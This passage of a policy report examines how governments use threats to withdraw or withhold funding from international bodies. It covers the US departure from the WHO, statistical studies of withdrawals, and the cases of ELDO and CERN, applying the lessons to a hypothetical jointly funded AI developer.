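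Some supporters of withdrawal hoped that it would also force the WHO to become more efficient. Critics replied that the United States would be less safe without the WHO's information about outbreaks. Judd Walson, a professor of international health at Johns Hopkins University, told Jerving that members receive details that the WHO does not publish, such as where Ebola patients live and how health workers traced their contacts. The United States has since signed bilateral health agreements that include data sharing, but Walson expects the United States to have difficulty getting them from countries with which it has poor relations.

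Political scientist Phillip Lipscy's argument about competition between organizations helps explain this. The US government can fund a vaccination program through many other channels, but a good substitute for the WHO's outbreak reporting would need almost every country to take part. The United States therefore has a much better outside option for some of the WHO's work than for the rest.

### How the WHO cut its budget and staff

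In February 2025 the WHO's secretariat proposed to budget as if the United States would not pay its dues. It called this the "78% model" because the United States owed the other 22 percent. The remaining members would pay their own shares, and nobody would cover the American one. Ramakrishnan (2025) reported in *Member States differ on response to U.S. withdrawal from WHO* that members disagreed about whether to shrink the budget at all.

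The WHO eventually cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to 林 (2026), *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Members had first settled for $4.9 billion, but the secretariat lowered its request again as the scale of the financial crisis became clear, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Why Multilateralism Needs More Solidarity*. Press reports often mention a 21 percent cut, which compares the final budget with the original $5.3 billion. The WHO's whole budget, including emergencies and polio, was $6.2 billion, 9 percent less than in 2024–25.

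On 20 May 2025 the Assembly approved the smaller budget and a second 20 percent increase in dues. According to the secretariat's draft figures, members other than the United States would owe about $537 million in 2026, up from $448 million in 2025. The extra $90 million a year would replace about 70 percent of the lost American dues, but none of the American voluntary money. More than half of the increase would come from China, whose dues would rise from $88 million to $138 million, about a quarter of the total owed by members other than the United States.

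The American exit hardly changed the share of the WHO's base budget that dues were supposed to cover. Dues would have covered 26 percent of the $5.3 billion originally planned, and without the American contribution they cover 26 percent of $4.2 billion. The WHO's goal is half. The Center for Global Development, a research group in Washington, puts the share at 17 percent, but that figure looks closer to the share of dues in the WHO's total revenue.

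Raising the rest has been hard. In January 2026 Tedros said that the WHO had found three quarters of its 2026–27 budget, leaving a gap of $1.05 billion (Cullinan 2026, *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*). In May, Diplomatic Courier's *WHA79 Redesigning Global Health Architecture Amid Rupture* put the gap at 45 percent. The two sources may count expected money differently. The Center for Global Development found that the WHO spent $3.4 billion in 2025 against revenue of $3.1 billion and drew on its reserves, so the Center expected further cuts.

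Staff losses were severe, although the counts differ. A WHO official told reporters in January 2026 that the workforce would be 22 percent smaller by June than in January 2025. Internal documents described by 林 show a loss of 2,371 from a staff of 9,401, or about a quarter. The WHO also merged its 76 headquarters departments into 34 and halved its senior management.

The health programs that suffered most are harder to identify. Voluntary US contributions had supported polio eradication, emergency response, and programs for mothers and young children. Experts quoted by CBS News expected work on polio, maternal and child health, and research on new viruses to be at particular risk. WHO officials promised to protect the agency's work on standards and guidelines, which many governments consider its greatest strength. If they keep that promise, more of the cuts will have to fall on direct help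 to countries.

Other governments were cutting health aid at the same time. Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports that global development aid for health fell by 21 percent between 2024 and 2025. American aid fell by 67 percent, and Germany, Britain and France each cut their bilateral health aid by at least a third. The withdrawal from the WHO therefore explains only part of what happened to health services in poorer countries.

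### The unpaid dues and the disputed exit

By January 2026 the United States had paid none of its dues for 2024 or 2025. Cullinan put the debt at $260.6 million, and later reports put it as high as $280 million. The Biden administration had also committed $490.3 million in voluntary contributions for those two years, and the WHO would not say how much had arrived.

The State Department refused to pay the dues. A spokesperson told Pharmaceutical Technology that the WHO's failures during the pandemic had cost the American economy at least $14 trillion, and that Americans had "paid more than enough to this organisation." The 1948 clause has no exception for a member that thinks the WHO has harmed it. Gostin thinks the refusal violates federal law. He tried to sue, but lawyers warned him that a court might not let him.

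On 22 January 2026 the administration announced that the United States had left. Solomon had said a few days earlier that only the member states could decide whether the country had met the conditions for its withdrawal. When the Executive Board met in February, Israel was the only board member to speak about the American exit, and it argued that there was nothing left to discuss, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). China, which was not on the board, said it was astonished by the silence and that members could not "enter or exit at their will."

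In May the Assembly dealt with the matter indirectly by agreeing to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the dues for 2024–25 were still unpaid. A committee approved the decision by consensus and without debate. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch that, for the WHO, the United States would remain a member until it paid. The WHO therefore counts 194 members, while KFF counts 193.

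As at UNESCO in 2013, the penalty cost the other members little, because the United States had already stopped paying dues and attending meetings. The same rule had more effect on Iran, which paid enough of its arrears before the vote to avoid suspension.

The uncertainty suits both sides, because the WHO keeps its claim to the money and the US government can ignore that claim. If the United States is still a member, its debt will grow by about $150 million a year on the draft scale for 2026. But Gostin doubts that the WHO would make a returning United States pay its old bills, since the organization has such a strong interest in getting the country back. He thinks a future president could rejoin by executive order, though the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress might insist on a role.

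### Argentina

Argentina gave notice soon after the United States, though in 1948 it had not reserved a right to leave. In January 2026, Tedros told members that they should not treat Argentina's notice as effective unless they wanted to abandon their past practice.

The Assembly took up the question in May. Paraguay proposed recognizing Argentina's exit, while a group led by Norway wanted to leave its status vague. As a compromise, members took note of Argentina's notice, decided that no further action was "desirable" for the moment, and said they would always welcome the country's cooperation (Sassmannshausen 2026, *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO*).

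Argentina's dues would have been about $3.4 million in 2026, so its departure did little financial damage. The greater risk was that more governments would follow. Israel said in February 2026 that it was under pressure to leave, according to Health Policy Watch's *Days After US Leaves WHO, Israel Warns it Faces Pressure to Withdraw*. Kennedy had invited other countries to join the United States in creating "new institutions", and he discussed the idea with Argentina's president, Javier Milei. But Washington has so far relied mainly on agreements with individual countries. KFF reported in March 2026 that the administration was considering a separate system for detecting outbreaks.

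### The Pandemic Agreement

The members who stayed could still reach a major agreement. In May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which sets out how countries should prevent pandemics, prepare for them and respond together. The United States was absent from the vote, which was 124 in favor and none against, with 11 abstentions.

The American absence may have made it easier to agree on the pandemic treaty. Negotiators missed their deadline in May 2024, while the United States was taking part, and finished the text within three months of its leaving the talks. They no longer had to satisfy a government with a large drug industry and a Senate unlikely to approve the treaty. Many also wanted to prove that the WHO could work without its largest donor.

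But the United States had helped shape the text for most of the negotiations. Its participation also had not prevented members from approving major changes in May 2024 to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and handling outbreaks.

The negotiators also postponed the most difficult part of the agreement, an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the vaccines and treatments developed from them. Poorer countries do not want to hand over samples and then wait behind richer countries for vaccines, as many did during COVID-19. Governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready.

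Members had planned to adopt the annex in May 2026, but they could not agree and extended the talks. They were still negotiating after an eighth round in September, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). The United States had left the talks more than a year and a half earlier, so the remaining disagreements were mostly among other countries. The US absence may have removed an obstacle in 2025, but not the main one.

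In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a separate declaration on pandemics with 153 votes in favor. Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026) reported that the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed it. The US exit has not stopped most countries from cooperating on health. But even if they finish the annex, the pandemic system will lack the United States, which has some of the world's most important laboratories and vaccine makers.

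### What the exit bought

The most certain gain for the United States is money. The Congressional Research Service put its dues at about $135 million for fiscal 2025 and its average voluntary contributions since 2012 at $237 million a year, for a total of roughly $370 million. But any administration can stop voluntary contributions without leaving. Leaving therefore saves only the dues, and the saving on past dues lasts only as long as they stay unpaid.

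As a member, the United States could also have refused most of the obligations it avoided by leaving. The Pandemic Agreement will apply only to countries that ratify it, and a member can reject changes to the International Health Regulations.

The WHO is now smaller and has fewer managers, as its American critics wanted, but it made these changes mainly because it had run short of money. They do not address the complaint about political influence. From Washington's point of view, the exit may have made that problem worse, because China is now the largest payer of dues and in May 2025 promised another $500 million over five years. China has not replaced the United States, however. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) found that China's voluntary contributions remained low in 2025, and Newtalk reported in October 2026 that nobody could trace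 any payment under the new pledge. If China counts its higher dues towards the $500 million, they would cover about half of it.

Late in 2026 the United States was still moving away from international health bodies. In September, *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) reported on an American proposal to stop funding the Pan American Health Organization, which also serves as the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Tedros's second term ends in 2027, and the Assembly is due to choose his successor that May. The United States will have no vote unless it pays its dues first. China has nominated Song Li, a health official.

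## Statistical studies and survey experiments: how often threats are made, carried out and rewarded

The UN, UNESCO and the WHO are large and famous, and one government did most of the withholding and leaving at all three. Researchers have counted exits and threats across hundreds of organizations, many of them obscure, to find out whether other governments behave the same way. Their counts are a fairly good guide to how often governments leave, but a much weaker one to how often a threat gets a government what it wants.

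### How often governments leave

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas built the largest dataset of exits from international organizations, mostly by searching news reports. It covers 198 countries and 534 organizations from 1914 to 2022 and contains 488 exits. About a fifth of these were suspensions, in which the other members forced a country out. The other 387 were withdrawals, or three or four a year worldwide.

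Withdrawals have not become more common, even though there are now many more organizations to leave. They peaked just before the Second World War, when the Axis powers and several other countries left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization. They peaked again around 1950, when Eastern European governments left the WHO, UNESCO and other global bodies.

The dataset covers only formal organizations, which have at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. According to Good Authority, a political science website, this excludes informal groups such as the G7, treaties with no permanent headquarters, the Paris climate agreement and the UN Human Rights Council. The count therefore omits some of the best-known American withdrawals of recent years.

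About half of the countries that leave an organization eventually return. The share was 40 percent in an earlier version of the data, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) used to study whether organizations survive in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* The United States rejoined six of the 12 organizations it left between 1919 and 2011. The median gap between announcing its exit and returning was 14 years, which is too long for an organization that has to pay its staff next month.

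### How often they carry out their threats

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to withdraw. Their 2024 paper, *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, lists 13 withdrawals that the United States carried out after giving formal notice between 1945 and 2022. The United States canceled at least two others, from the Universal Postal Union and, in 2021, from the WHO. On this record, other members can often ignore a threat made without formal notice, but they should expect a government that has given notice to leave unless something changes.

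A second dataset makes the 90 percent figure look less certain. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) counted more than 120 threats to leave regional organizations since 1945, and more than 50 actual exits. If a threat came before every exit, governments carried out roughly 40 percent of their threats. The share was lower if many countries left without threatening first, but the two totals alone don't show whether they did. The share also depends on what counts as a threat. If a president complains about the same alliance at ten rallies, that could be counted as one threat or ten.

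Neither figure measures how often threats fail. A government may drop a threat because the other members gave in, because they refused and it was bluffing, or because it only wanted to please voters. Suppose that governments make 100 threats and carry out 10. The share carried out is 10 percent whether the other members made concessions in 60 of the remaining 90 cases, which would mean that threatening to leave works very well, or in only five, which would mean that it hardly works at all.

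### Which governments leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that a government is more likely to withdraw when its preferences have moved away from those of the other members. It then dislikes more of what the organization does and has fewer allies who could help change it. Countries whose power is declining are also more likely to leave. They can expect a weaker bargaining position later, so they have a reason to force a decision now, while rising powers can wait.

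Populism and nationalism do not predict withdrawal across the whole dataset. They have contributed to some exits, but many populist and nationalist governments criticize international organizations without leaving them. The test for nationalism used data from 1975 to 2014, before Britain voted to leave the European Union and Trump took office. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find no sign that countries are more likely to leave organizations with strong enforcement powers, though other researchers disagree.

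These are correlations among rare events. Even a government that has become an outlier will stay in almost all of its organizations in any given year. The results also do not show who wins concessions, because a government that got what it wanted had no reason to leave and so is not counted among the exits.

### Which organizations let members leave

Daßler and colleagues, whose model treats the right to leave as insurance for governments that expect to be outvoted, tested the idea on organizations founded between 1944 and 2014. If they are right, exit clauses should be rarer where every member already has a veto. Daßler and colleagues found the following:

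| Voting rule | Organizations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41 percent |
| Majority, one vote each | 122 | 70 | 57 percent |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77 percent |

The pattern held after controlling for differences in subject, size and the power of the members. The odds of having an exit clause were then about four times as high for organizations that did not require unanimity as for those that did, although missing data cut the sample from 264 organizations to 171. The researchers do not claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since founders usually negotiate both at once.

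The founders of a joint AI developer might well give the largest contributors more votes. Organizations of that kind usually let their members leave.

### A threat that worked: the Universal Postal Union

In 2023 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas published a study of when withdrawal threats lead to reform. They have since described the conditions for success as "quite nuanced" and noted that even important states do not always get what they want. They also point to a selection problem. Only governments that can bear the consequences of leaving can make a believable threat, so the results of their threats are a poor guide to what would happen if other governments made them.

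Their clearest example of success is the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that sets the rates national postal services pay one another for delivering mail from abroad. China paid so little under the old rates that mailing a small package from China to the United States could cost less than mailing it between American cities. The Trump administration wanted to set its own rates for such packages.

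In October 2018 the United States gave one year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, and said it would stay if the rates for delivering mail from abroad changed. The members met in Geneva in September 2019, a few weeks before the notice ran out, and agreed that the countries receiving the most mail from abroad could start setting their own rates, within limits, in July 2020, and that others could follow from 2021. The United States then canceled its notice.

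Several things made this demand easier to meet than those at UNESCO and the WHO. It was specific, and members could meet it partly or in stages. Some other countries that received many packages from China had the same complaint. The president could cancel the notice without Congress. The United States had leverage mainly because it received so much mail and other members wanted to keep reaching American addresses. Its dues gave it much less leverage.

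The history of the International Whaling Commission also suggests that the type of demand matters. In 1959 several whaling countries threatened to leave over their quotas. Britain and Japan dropped their threats when the commission adjusted its policies. The Netherlands left but came back in 1962. In 1982 the commission agreed to stop commercial whaling. Canada left that year, Iceland left in 1992, and Japan announced its exit in 2018 after years of failed negotiations. Members can raise a quota by a few hundred whales to keep a country in, but they have much less room to compromise over a complete ban.

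Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also give NATO as an example. After Trump threatened to leave in 2018, the allies moved faster towards their 2014 promise to spend 2 percent of national income on defense. The threat may well have helped, but it cannot explain the whole increase, because European defense spending had started to rise after Russia seized Crimea, before Trump took office.

Panke and colleagues used case studies to examine what happened in regional organizations after a threat or an exit. They found that more pressure made institutional change more likely, but that the result also depended on outside events and on what the other members wanted. The organizations often became stronger, but this does not mean that the threats succeeded, since a government that wants to weaken an organization has failed if the other members strengthen it in response. The case studies were exploratory,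 so they cannot show how often each result occurs.

### What leaving costs a government

A government that leaves a treaty may find it harder to make agreements afterwards. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* tests this using every multilateral treaty registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. Governments ratified these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew unilaterally 572 times. Schmidt studied the 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave, because other governments may have expected later exits.

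Schmidt compared countries that belonged to a treaty with countries that did not, before and after each exit. Over the next seven years, members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the country that had left than they otherwise would have, while he found no similar effect among non-members. The drop was larger when the exit attracted more attention. It extended to agreements on other subjects only when the treaty concerned security or economics.

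The comparison with non-members helps rule out explanations that would affect all countries equally, such as a general loss of interest in treaties. It is less useful if the country was already quarreling with its fellow members, who might have signed fewer agreements with it anyway. The study also covers treaties, many of which have no organization or budget.

*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) examines organizations directly and finds that the damage to a country's reputation with investors and other governments varies with its earlier reputation and with that of the organization it leaves. The material costs, tested only for economic organizations, which make up more than half of the total, were limited on average. One likely reason is that governments tend to leave when they expect to lose little, so the average is a poor guide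 to what a government would lose by leaving an organization it depended on.

These costs are real but probably too small to stop a determined government.

### Whether the organization survives

To study survival, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014. They counted an organization as dead if it fell below three members, closed its secretariat or went ten years without a general meeting, but not if it merged or was replaced. By this definition, 136 died. Their survival model estimates how much an event such as a withdrawal changes an organization's risk of death in the following year, after allowing for the world wars and for differences in region, subject and size.

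Withdrawals in general made no clear difference to whether an organization died, and neither did the number of members leaving at once. But an organization was about five times as likely to die in the year after a founding member announced its exit. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 20 times. Founders announced only 74 withdrawals in the sample, and fewer than 1 percent of organizations died in a normal year, so the result probably rests on a few deaths. A founder's exit may also be a symptom of decline. Founding members left the Warsaw Pact shortly before it ended, for example, but the end of the Cold War caused both.

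More surprisingly, when an economically powerful member announced its exit, the organization's estimated risk of death fell almost to zero. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted a member as economically powerful if its economy was in the top fifth or among the three largest in the organization. They suggest that the shock may lead to reforms, that the remaining members may draw together, or that the powerful member may come back.

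This is weak evidence that losing a rich member helps. An estimate so close to zero almost certainly means that no organization in the sample died in the year after such an announcement. But there were only about 100 of these announcements, so at the normal death rate of 0.7 percent a year, the chance of seeing no deaths would be about even. Over a longer period, five of the 51 organizations that lost a powerful member died. The results for both founders and rich members are also no longer statistically significant if exits are dated from the year they take effect.

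The effect of a member's return is also hard to judge. Organizations were more likely to survive if the country that left came back, but some of this link is automatic, because a country can return only to an organization that still exists.

These findings are consistent with the damage that the loss of American money did to UNESCO and the WHO, because survival is a very low standard. An organization can meet it by keeping a small office and holding one general meeting every ten years. UNESCO's 29 percent budget cut after 2011 would not show up in the results. A joint AI developer that could no longer pay for chips and electricity might stop building AI but still count as a survivor because it kept its secretariat and went on meeting.

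The International Bauxite Association may be a closer comparison, because it needed more from its members than money. Its members were countries that mined bauxite, the ore used to make aluminum. The association tried to influence the bauxite market, and it had little purpose without the largest producer, Australia, which supplied about 30 percent of the world's bauxite. Australia announced in 1991 that it would leave. Other important members left too, funding problems grew, and the association dissolved.

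The main funder of a joint AI developer would probably be both a founder and a rich member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimated the effects of being a founder and being rich separately, and these effects point in opposite directions, so their study cannot show which would matter more.

### When other members follow

Most withdrawals do not lead other countries to leave. The risk is higher when a powerful country leaves. The usual example is the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which helps poorer countries develop their industries.

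UNIDO first lost a major member, and a quarter of its budget, when the United States left at the end of 1996. It then cut its staff and reorganized. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of these reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised substantial extra contributions. UNIDO's director-general later tried to bring the United States back but failed.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recount that Britain left UNIDO in 2012, and that this time eight other members followed. Lithuania left the same year and New Zealand in 2013. France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia had all left by the end of 2017. Denmark had helped to rescue the organization in the 1990s.

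It is unclear how far Britain's departure caused the later exits. It left the other donors with more of the cost and may have made leaving look respectable. But several of these governments were also short of money after the financial crisis and may have shared Britain's doubts about UNIDO. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledge that a shared complaint can produce a cluster of exits without one exit prompting another. UNIDO also works in development, where Lipscy expects donors to have many alternatives.

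The two episodes suggest that a member's share of the budget is a poor predictor of whether others will follow it out. The remaining donors rallied behind UNIDO when it lost a quarter of its income, but they gradually left after a smaller contributor withdrew. UNIDO survived both times, although it lost nine members between 2012 and 2017.

### Whether voters reward a leader for leaving

A threat to leave is more believable if the leader would gain at home from leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested whether American voters would reward a leader for leaving, using four survey experiments during Trump's first term. They registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that fit.

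In two of the experiments, people chose between imaginary candidates whose personal characteristics and policies varied, including whether they promised to leave an international organization. That promise tended to attract Republicans and put off Democrats. In the other two, people read different descriptions of a withdrawal. Support for leaving rose when the description presented it as serving American national interests, for example by saving money or protecting national security. Independents accounted for most of the change. Even so, a large share of the public wanted to stay in organizations that had been described as flawed.

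Americans might react differently outside a survey because nobody would first explain the organization to them. Good Authority reports a survey in which 53 percent of American adults said they had never heard of the International Criminal Court. Voters who have never heard of an organization are unlikely to choose a president because of it. The experiments also cover only one country during one unusual presidency.

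How politicians talk about cost may also matter. *At What Cost?* (Brutger and Clark, 2021) predicts that conservatives will react more strongly than others both to hearing how much the United States pays and to hearing how much influence the money buys. A government that paid half the cost of a joint AI developer could cite that share either to defend its membership or to attack it.

Leaders can also change what their supporters think. Good Authority describes newer research in the United States and Argentina, which found that signs of withdrawal weakened support for the Paris climate agreement, especially among the withdrawing leader's supporters. Threatening to leave could therefore increase the political reward for leaving.

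The partisan gap suggests that a threat could gain or lose credibility with each election, as happened at the WHO in 2021. But of the 13 American withdrawals between 1945 and 2022, seven began under Democratic presidents and six under Republicans. Many were from bodies that few voters would notice, such as the International Rubber Study Group, which the Obama administration decided to leave in 2011.

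### The order to leave 66 bodies

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. That looks like almost twenty years' worth of withdrawals at the worldwide rate of three or four a year.

The comparison is misleading because most of the 66 are not the kind of organization that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count. About half are part of the UN system, including four regional economic commissions under the same UN council. Many of the rest are forums, coalitions, funds and programs. Some of the 66, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States cannot formally leave them. The United States belongs to about 90 formal organizations, and only a handful of those are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, a center for preserving cultural property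 and the Colombo Plan, which promotes development in Asia.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas therefore call the plan's withdrawals from formal organizations limited in scale. They are still unusual for the United States, which had never announced more than two in a year before 2026. This order contained at least four. The list also includes the UN climate convention, which matters far more than most of the formal organizations on it.

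In some ways the order follows earlier patterns. Withdrawals usually cluster because one country is leaving several organizations at once. Canada left three, including the tropical timber body, in the early 2010s to save money. Trump's list also avoids the organizations where the United States has the most power, such as the World Bank and the UN itself. According to IDDRI's *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations*, the United States was already selective about international organizations before Trump, and his 2025 decisions took that approach much further.

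The order fits less well with the idea that governments leave to bargain. A government seeking reform would normally choose an organization it wanted to stay in and tell the other members what to change. Leaving dozens of minor bodies at once looks more like dropping unwanted commitments. The remaining members may have little to offer that would bring the United States back, though a later president could decide to rejoin.

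In September 2026 the United States also gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026). It was considering leaving other organizations too. Israel has left UN Women and six other organizations, according to Just Security, an American law and policy website. This is some sign that other countries are following the United States, but it is weak evidence of what other governments will do, because Israel is a close US ally with its own grievances against the UN.

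### What the datasets miss

Public sources probably make withdrawal threats look less effective than they are, because the threats most likely to work may be the hardest to find. A diplomat can tell an organization's director in private that his government will leave unless a program changes. If the director changes the program, the government stays and no newspaper reports the threat. But if a president threatens at a rally to leave and then does nothing, that adds another unfulfilled threat to the public record.

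Datasets of exits have a related problem. They leave out threats that succeeded, because the country stayed. The count of completed American withdrawals omits the Universal Postal Union dispute for this reason. It includes only cases in which the demands failed or the government wanted to leave whatever the others offered.

Reporters also cover large countries more than small ones. They follow an American president's remarks about NATO closely, but they may never hear that a small country is unhappy with a fisheries commission. The Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community, a regional group, after complaining about annual dues of $550,000, and later rejoined. That case reached the news because the country left. If the other members had quietly reduced its dues, researchers might never have found it.

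None of these datasets includes cases where a government withholds dues but remains a member. The United States used financial pressure to change its share of the UN budget in 2000 without leaving the UN, so one of the best-documented successes of such pressure is missing from the data on withdrawal. There is no comparable count of how often governments withhold dues and what they gain by it.

For a joint AI developer, the most serious gap in these studies is that they include no member that pays half the budget. The United States paid about a quarter of UNIDO's budget and usually pays 22 percent of assessed dues at the UN, UNESCO and the WHO. The remaining members must pay a third more to replace the money of a member that paid a quarter of the budget, and twice as much if it paid half. Averages from organizations with dozens of contributors cannot show whether governments would pay double,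 particularly if they also had to replace the departing member's chips and engineers. The closest precedents are expensive technology projects that a few governments built together, and there are too few of them for a statistical study.

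## Evidence from jointly funded technology projects: Intelsat, ITER, CERN and ELDO

Intelsat ran the first global satellite system. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, has built a series of particle accelerators. ITER is building a fusion reactor in France, much of which is complete, and the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) was responsible for a rocket that never worked. Governments funded each project jointly, with a few of them paying most of the bill. Members of ELDO, CERN and ITER threatened to leave, left, or stopped paying. At Intelsat, the largest member gave up control by agreement.

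### ELDO: a successful threat and a failed rocket

Britain founded ELDO to save Blue Streak, a rocket it had developed as a nuclear missile. It gave up on that use in 1960, then spent £350,000 a month keeping the team together while it looked for partners. It first proposed to share the cost as CERN did, in proportion to national income, with no country paying more than 25 percent. *A History of the European Space Agency* (2000) recounts that the other governments balked. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was preparing to apply to join the European Economic Community and did not want the project to fail, so Britain kept raising its offer. In 1961 it promised to pay a third of the cost, and it ended up paying 38.79 percent.

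Britain built the rocket's first stage, France the second and Germany the third. Italy built a test satellite, and Australia provided the launch site.

By 1966 the estimated cost of ELDO's rocket had risen from £70 million to £158 million, and France had vetoed Britain's application to the Community. Britain's part of the rocket was working. Fred Mulley, the British aviation minister, told the other members that the finished rocket would be obsolete by 1969 and that American rockets would be cheaper. On 3 June Britain announced that it would pay nothing beyond what it had already committed.

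Britain had a good outside option. It could have combined Blue Streak with a smaller British rocket, or simply bought launches from the United States. The others had no first stage without Britain. They replied that the treaty obliged members to finish any program they had started. The Dutch added that Britain was leaving just when its own part was complete, before the Netherlands had gained much from the project. But within a week they also offered to cut its share, and in July the members agreed on a new scale:

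| Member | Old share | Share from January 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 38.79 percent | 27 percent |
| Germany | 22.01 percent | 27 percent |
| France | 23.93 percent | 25 percent |
| Italy | 9.78 percent | 12 percent |
| Belgium and the Netherlands together | 5.49 percent | 9 percent |

The members also limited further spending to about £118 million. At that level, the cut in Britain's share would cost the other members about £14 million. If Britain had left, they would have had to replace about £46 million and find another first stage, so giving in was much cheaper.

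Mulley later told Parliament that Britain had never intended to leave, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1966). Opposition members plainly did not believe him. He also boasted that his predecessor had kept offering more money, whereas he had "tended to go down and down." If Britain never intended to leave, the threat was a bluff that worked because the other member states could not safely ignore it.

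Other members also demanded concessions. Italy accepted a larger share only in return for the lead role on a new upper stage. France insisted on moving operational launches to its territory in South America, which angered Australia, whose rival site at Darwin lost. Every member was also promised contracts worth at least 80 percent of what it paid.

These bargains made it harder to choose the best design. In 1965 most members of a technical working group concluded that the best way to save money was to drop the French second stage, which would have saved about £18 million. The French members refused, and ELDO kept the stage.

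The 1966 settlement included measures to discourage a country from leaving once it was building part of the rocket, but in 1968 Britain announced that it would not contribute beyond its existing obligations. ELDO's rocket never put a satellite into orbit, and the members canceled it in 1973. SpaceNews quotes ELDO's successor, the European Space Agency (ESA), as blaming "technological failure, cost overruns and political dispute."

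Britain's threat was probably not the main cause of ELDO's failure. The British first stage generally worked, and most of the later trouble came from the stages above it. Stronger central management might have caught those problems, but ELDO had left much of the contracting to national governments. The 1966 reforms gave its secretariat more control, several years into the program.

ESA instead requires all members to pay for its science program but lets each choose whether to join most of the expensive projects. In 1987 Britain refused to join a plan to develop the Ariane 5 rocket, a small space plane and parts of a space station. The other members went ahead, with France paying 45 percent of the cost of Ariane 5 and Germany 22 percent, according to Physics Today. Britain later agreed to pay for about 5 percent of the space station work. Because it could refuse a project without leaving the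 agency, Britain had less reason to threaten the whole organization. But Ariane 5 depended on France even more than ELDO had depended on Britain.

### CERN: refusing Spain, accommodating Britain

CERN's members mostly pay in cash, and its own staff oversee the building of its accelerators. If a member leaves, CERN therefore loses funding but not accelerator parts.

Spain joined CERN in the early 1960s and soon had trouble paying. CERN reduced Spain's dues by 50 percent in 1964, 35 percent in 1965 and 20 percent in 1966. In September 1966 Spain asked for another 35 percent reduction from 1967 onward, and CERN's finance committee refused. CERN's *Spain quits* shows that Spain gave notice, then asked CERN to suspend it while the government looked for a way to stay. In June 1969 Spain confirmed that it had not found one and had left as of 31 December 1968.

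CERN could manage without Spain, and a permanent discount might have led other members to ask for one. Spain rejoined in 1983 and by 2023 was providing about 7 percent of members' contributions.

Britain was harder to ignore. In the early 1980s its dues rose by about 15 percent because CERN recalculated members' national incomes, and by another 15 percent because the pound fell against the Swiss franc. The research council that paid the dues also funded other British science, so every increase meant cuts elsewhere. In 1984 the government's science advisers asked a committee under the chemist John Kendrew to review Britain's spending on particle physics. Before the committee reported, the foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, warned a colleague in *Proposed Review of High Energy Particle Physics* that others would inevitably take the review as a sign that Britain meant to leave.

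In June 1985 the committee recommended cutting Britain's contribution by a quarter by 1991, and staying after 1989 only if membership became much cheaper. Under the dues formula, Britain's dues could fall by a quarter only if CERN's whole budget did, unless other members paid more. Physics Today's *British particle physicists reject proposed cuts for CERN* reported that CERN would lose less money if Britain left. If Britain paid 16 of every 100 francs, for example, its departure would cost CERN 16, while cutting everyone's dues by a quarter would cost 25. A British delegate at a CERN council meeting that month found no support for drastic cuts.

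Britain then proposed an outside review of CERN's costs, and the other members agreed. The panel, led by the French physicist Anatole Abragam, strongly criticized CERN's management. In 1987 the panel urged CERN in its interim report to cut 500 of its 3,500 jobs within two years, but paying people to leave would cost money at first. Turney noted in *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings* that the panel had not found the quick savings Britain wanted.

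The members settled on slower changes. They let 230 employees leave early and planned to reduce the staff to 2,950 by the end of 1996. They also adopted a new dues formula that would lower Britain's payments, mainly at Italy's expense, but refused to introduce it before 1990. On 15 December 1988 Britain announced that it would stay. Kenneth Baker, the education and science secretary, said that CERN had made enough progress but Britain expected further savings (Hansard (1988)).

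Britain thus got a better formula and a leaner laboratory, though the members never accepted a 25 percent budget cut. The review let them offer Britain something that also benefited the other members. Timing also helped, because CERN was building LEP, a new accelerator due to open in 1989, and Kendrew's committee had assumed that Britain could not reasonably leave before then. By the time leaving was realistic, LEP was almost ready to use.

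The settlement did not stop rising CERN dues from threatening other British research. By 1991 the dues had unexpectedly risen again, and the research council planned to close a nuclear physics facility in northern England to pay them, according to Europhysics News (1991). In 1985 CERN's director-general had suggested that Britain pay its dues from a separate budget, as many other members did. That would have kept increases in the dues from setting British scientists against CERN.

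### ITER: a treaty that makes leaving expensive

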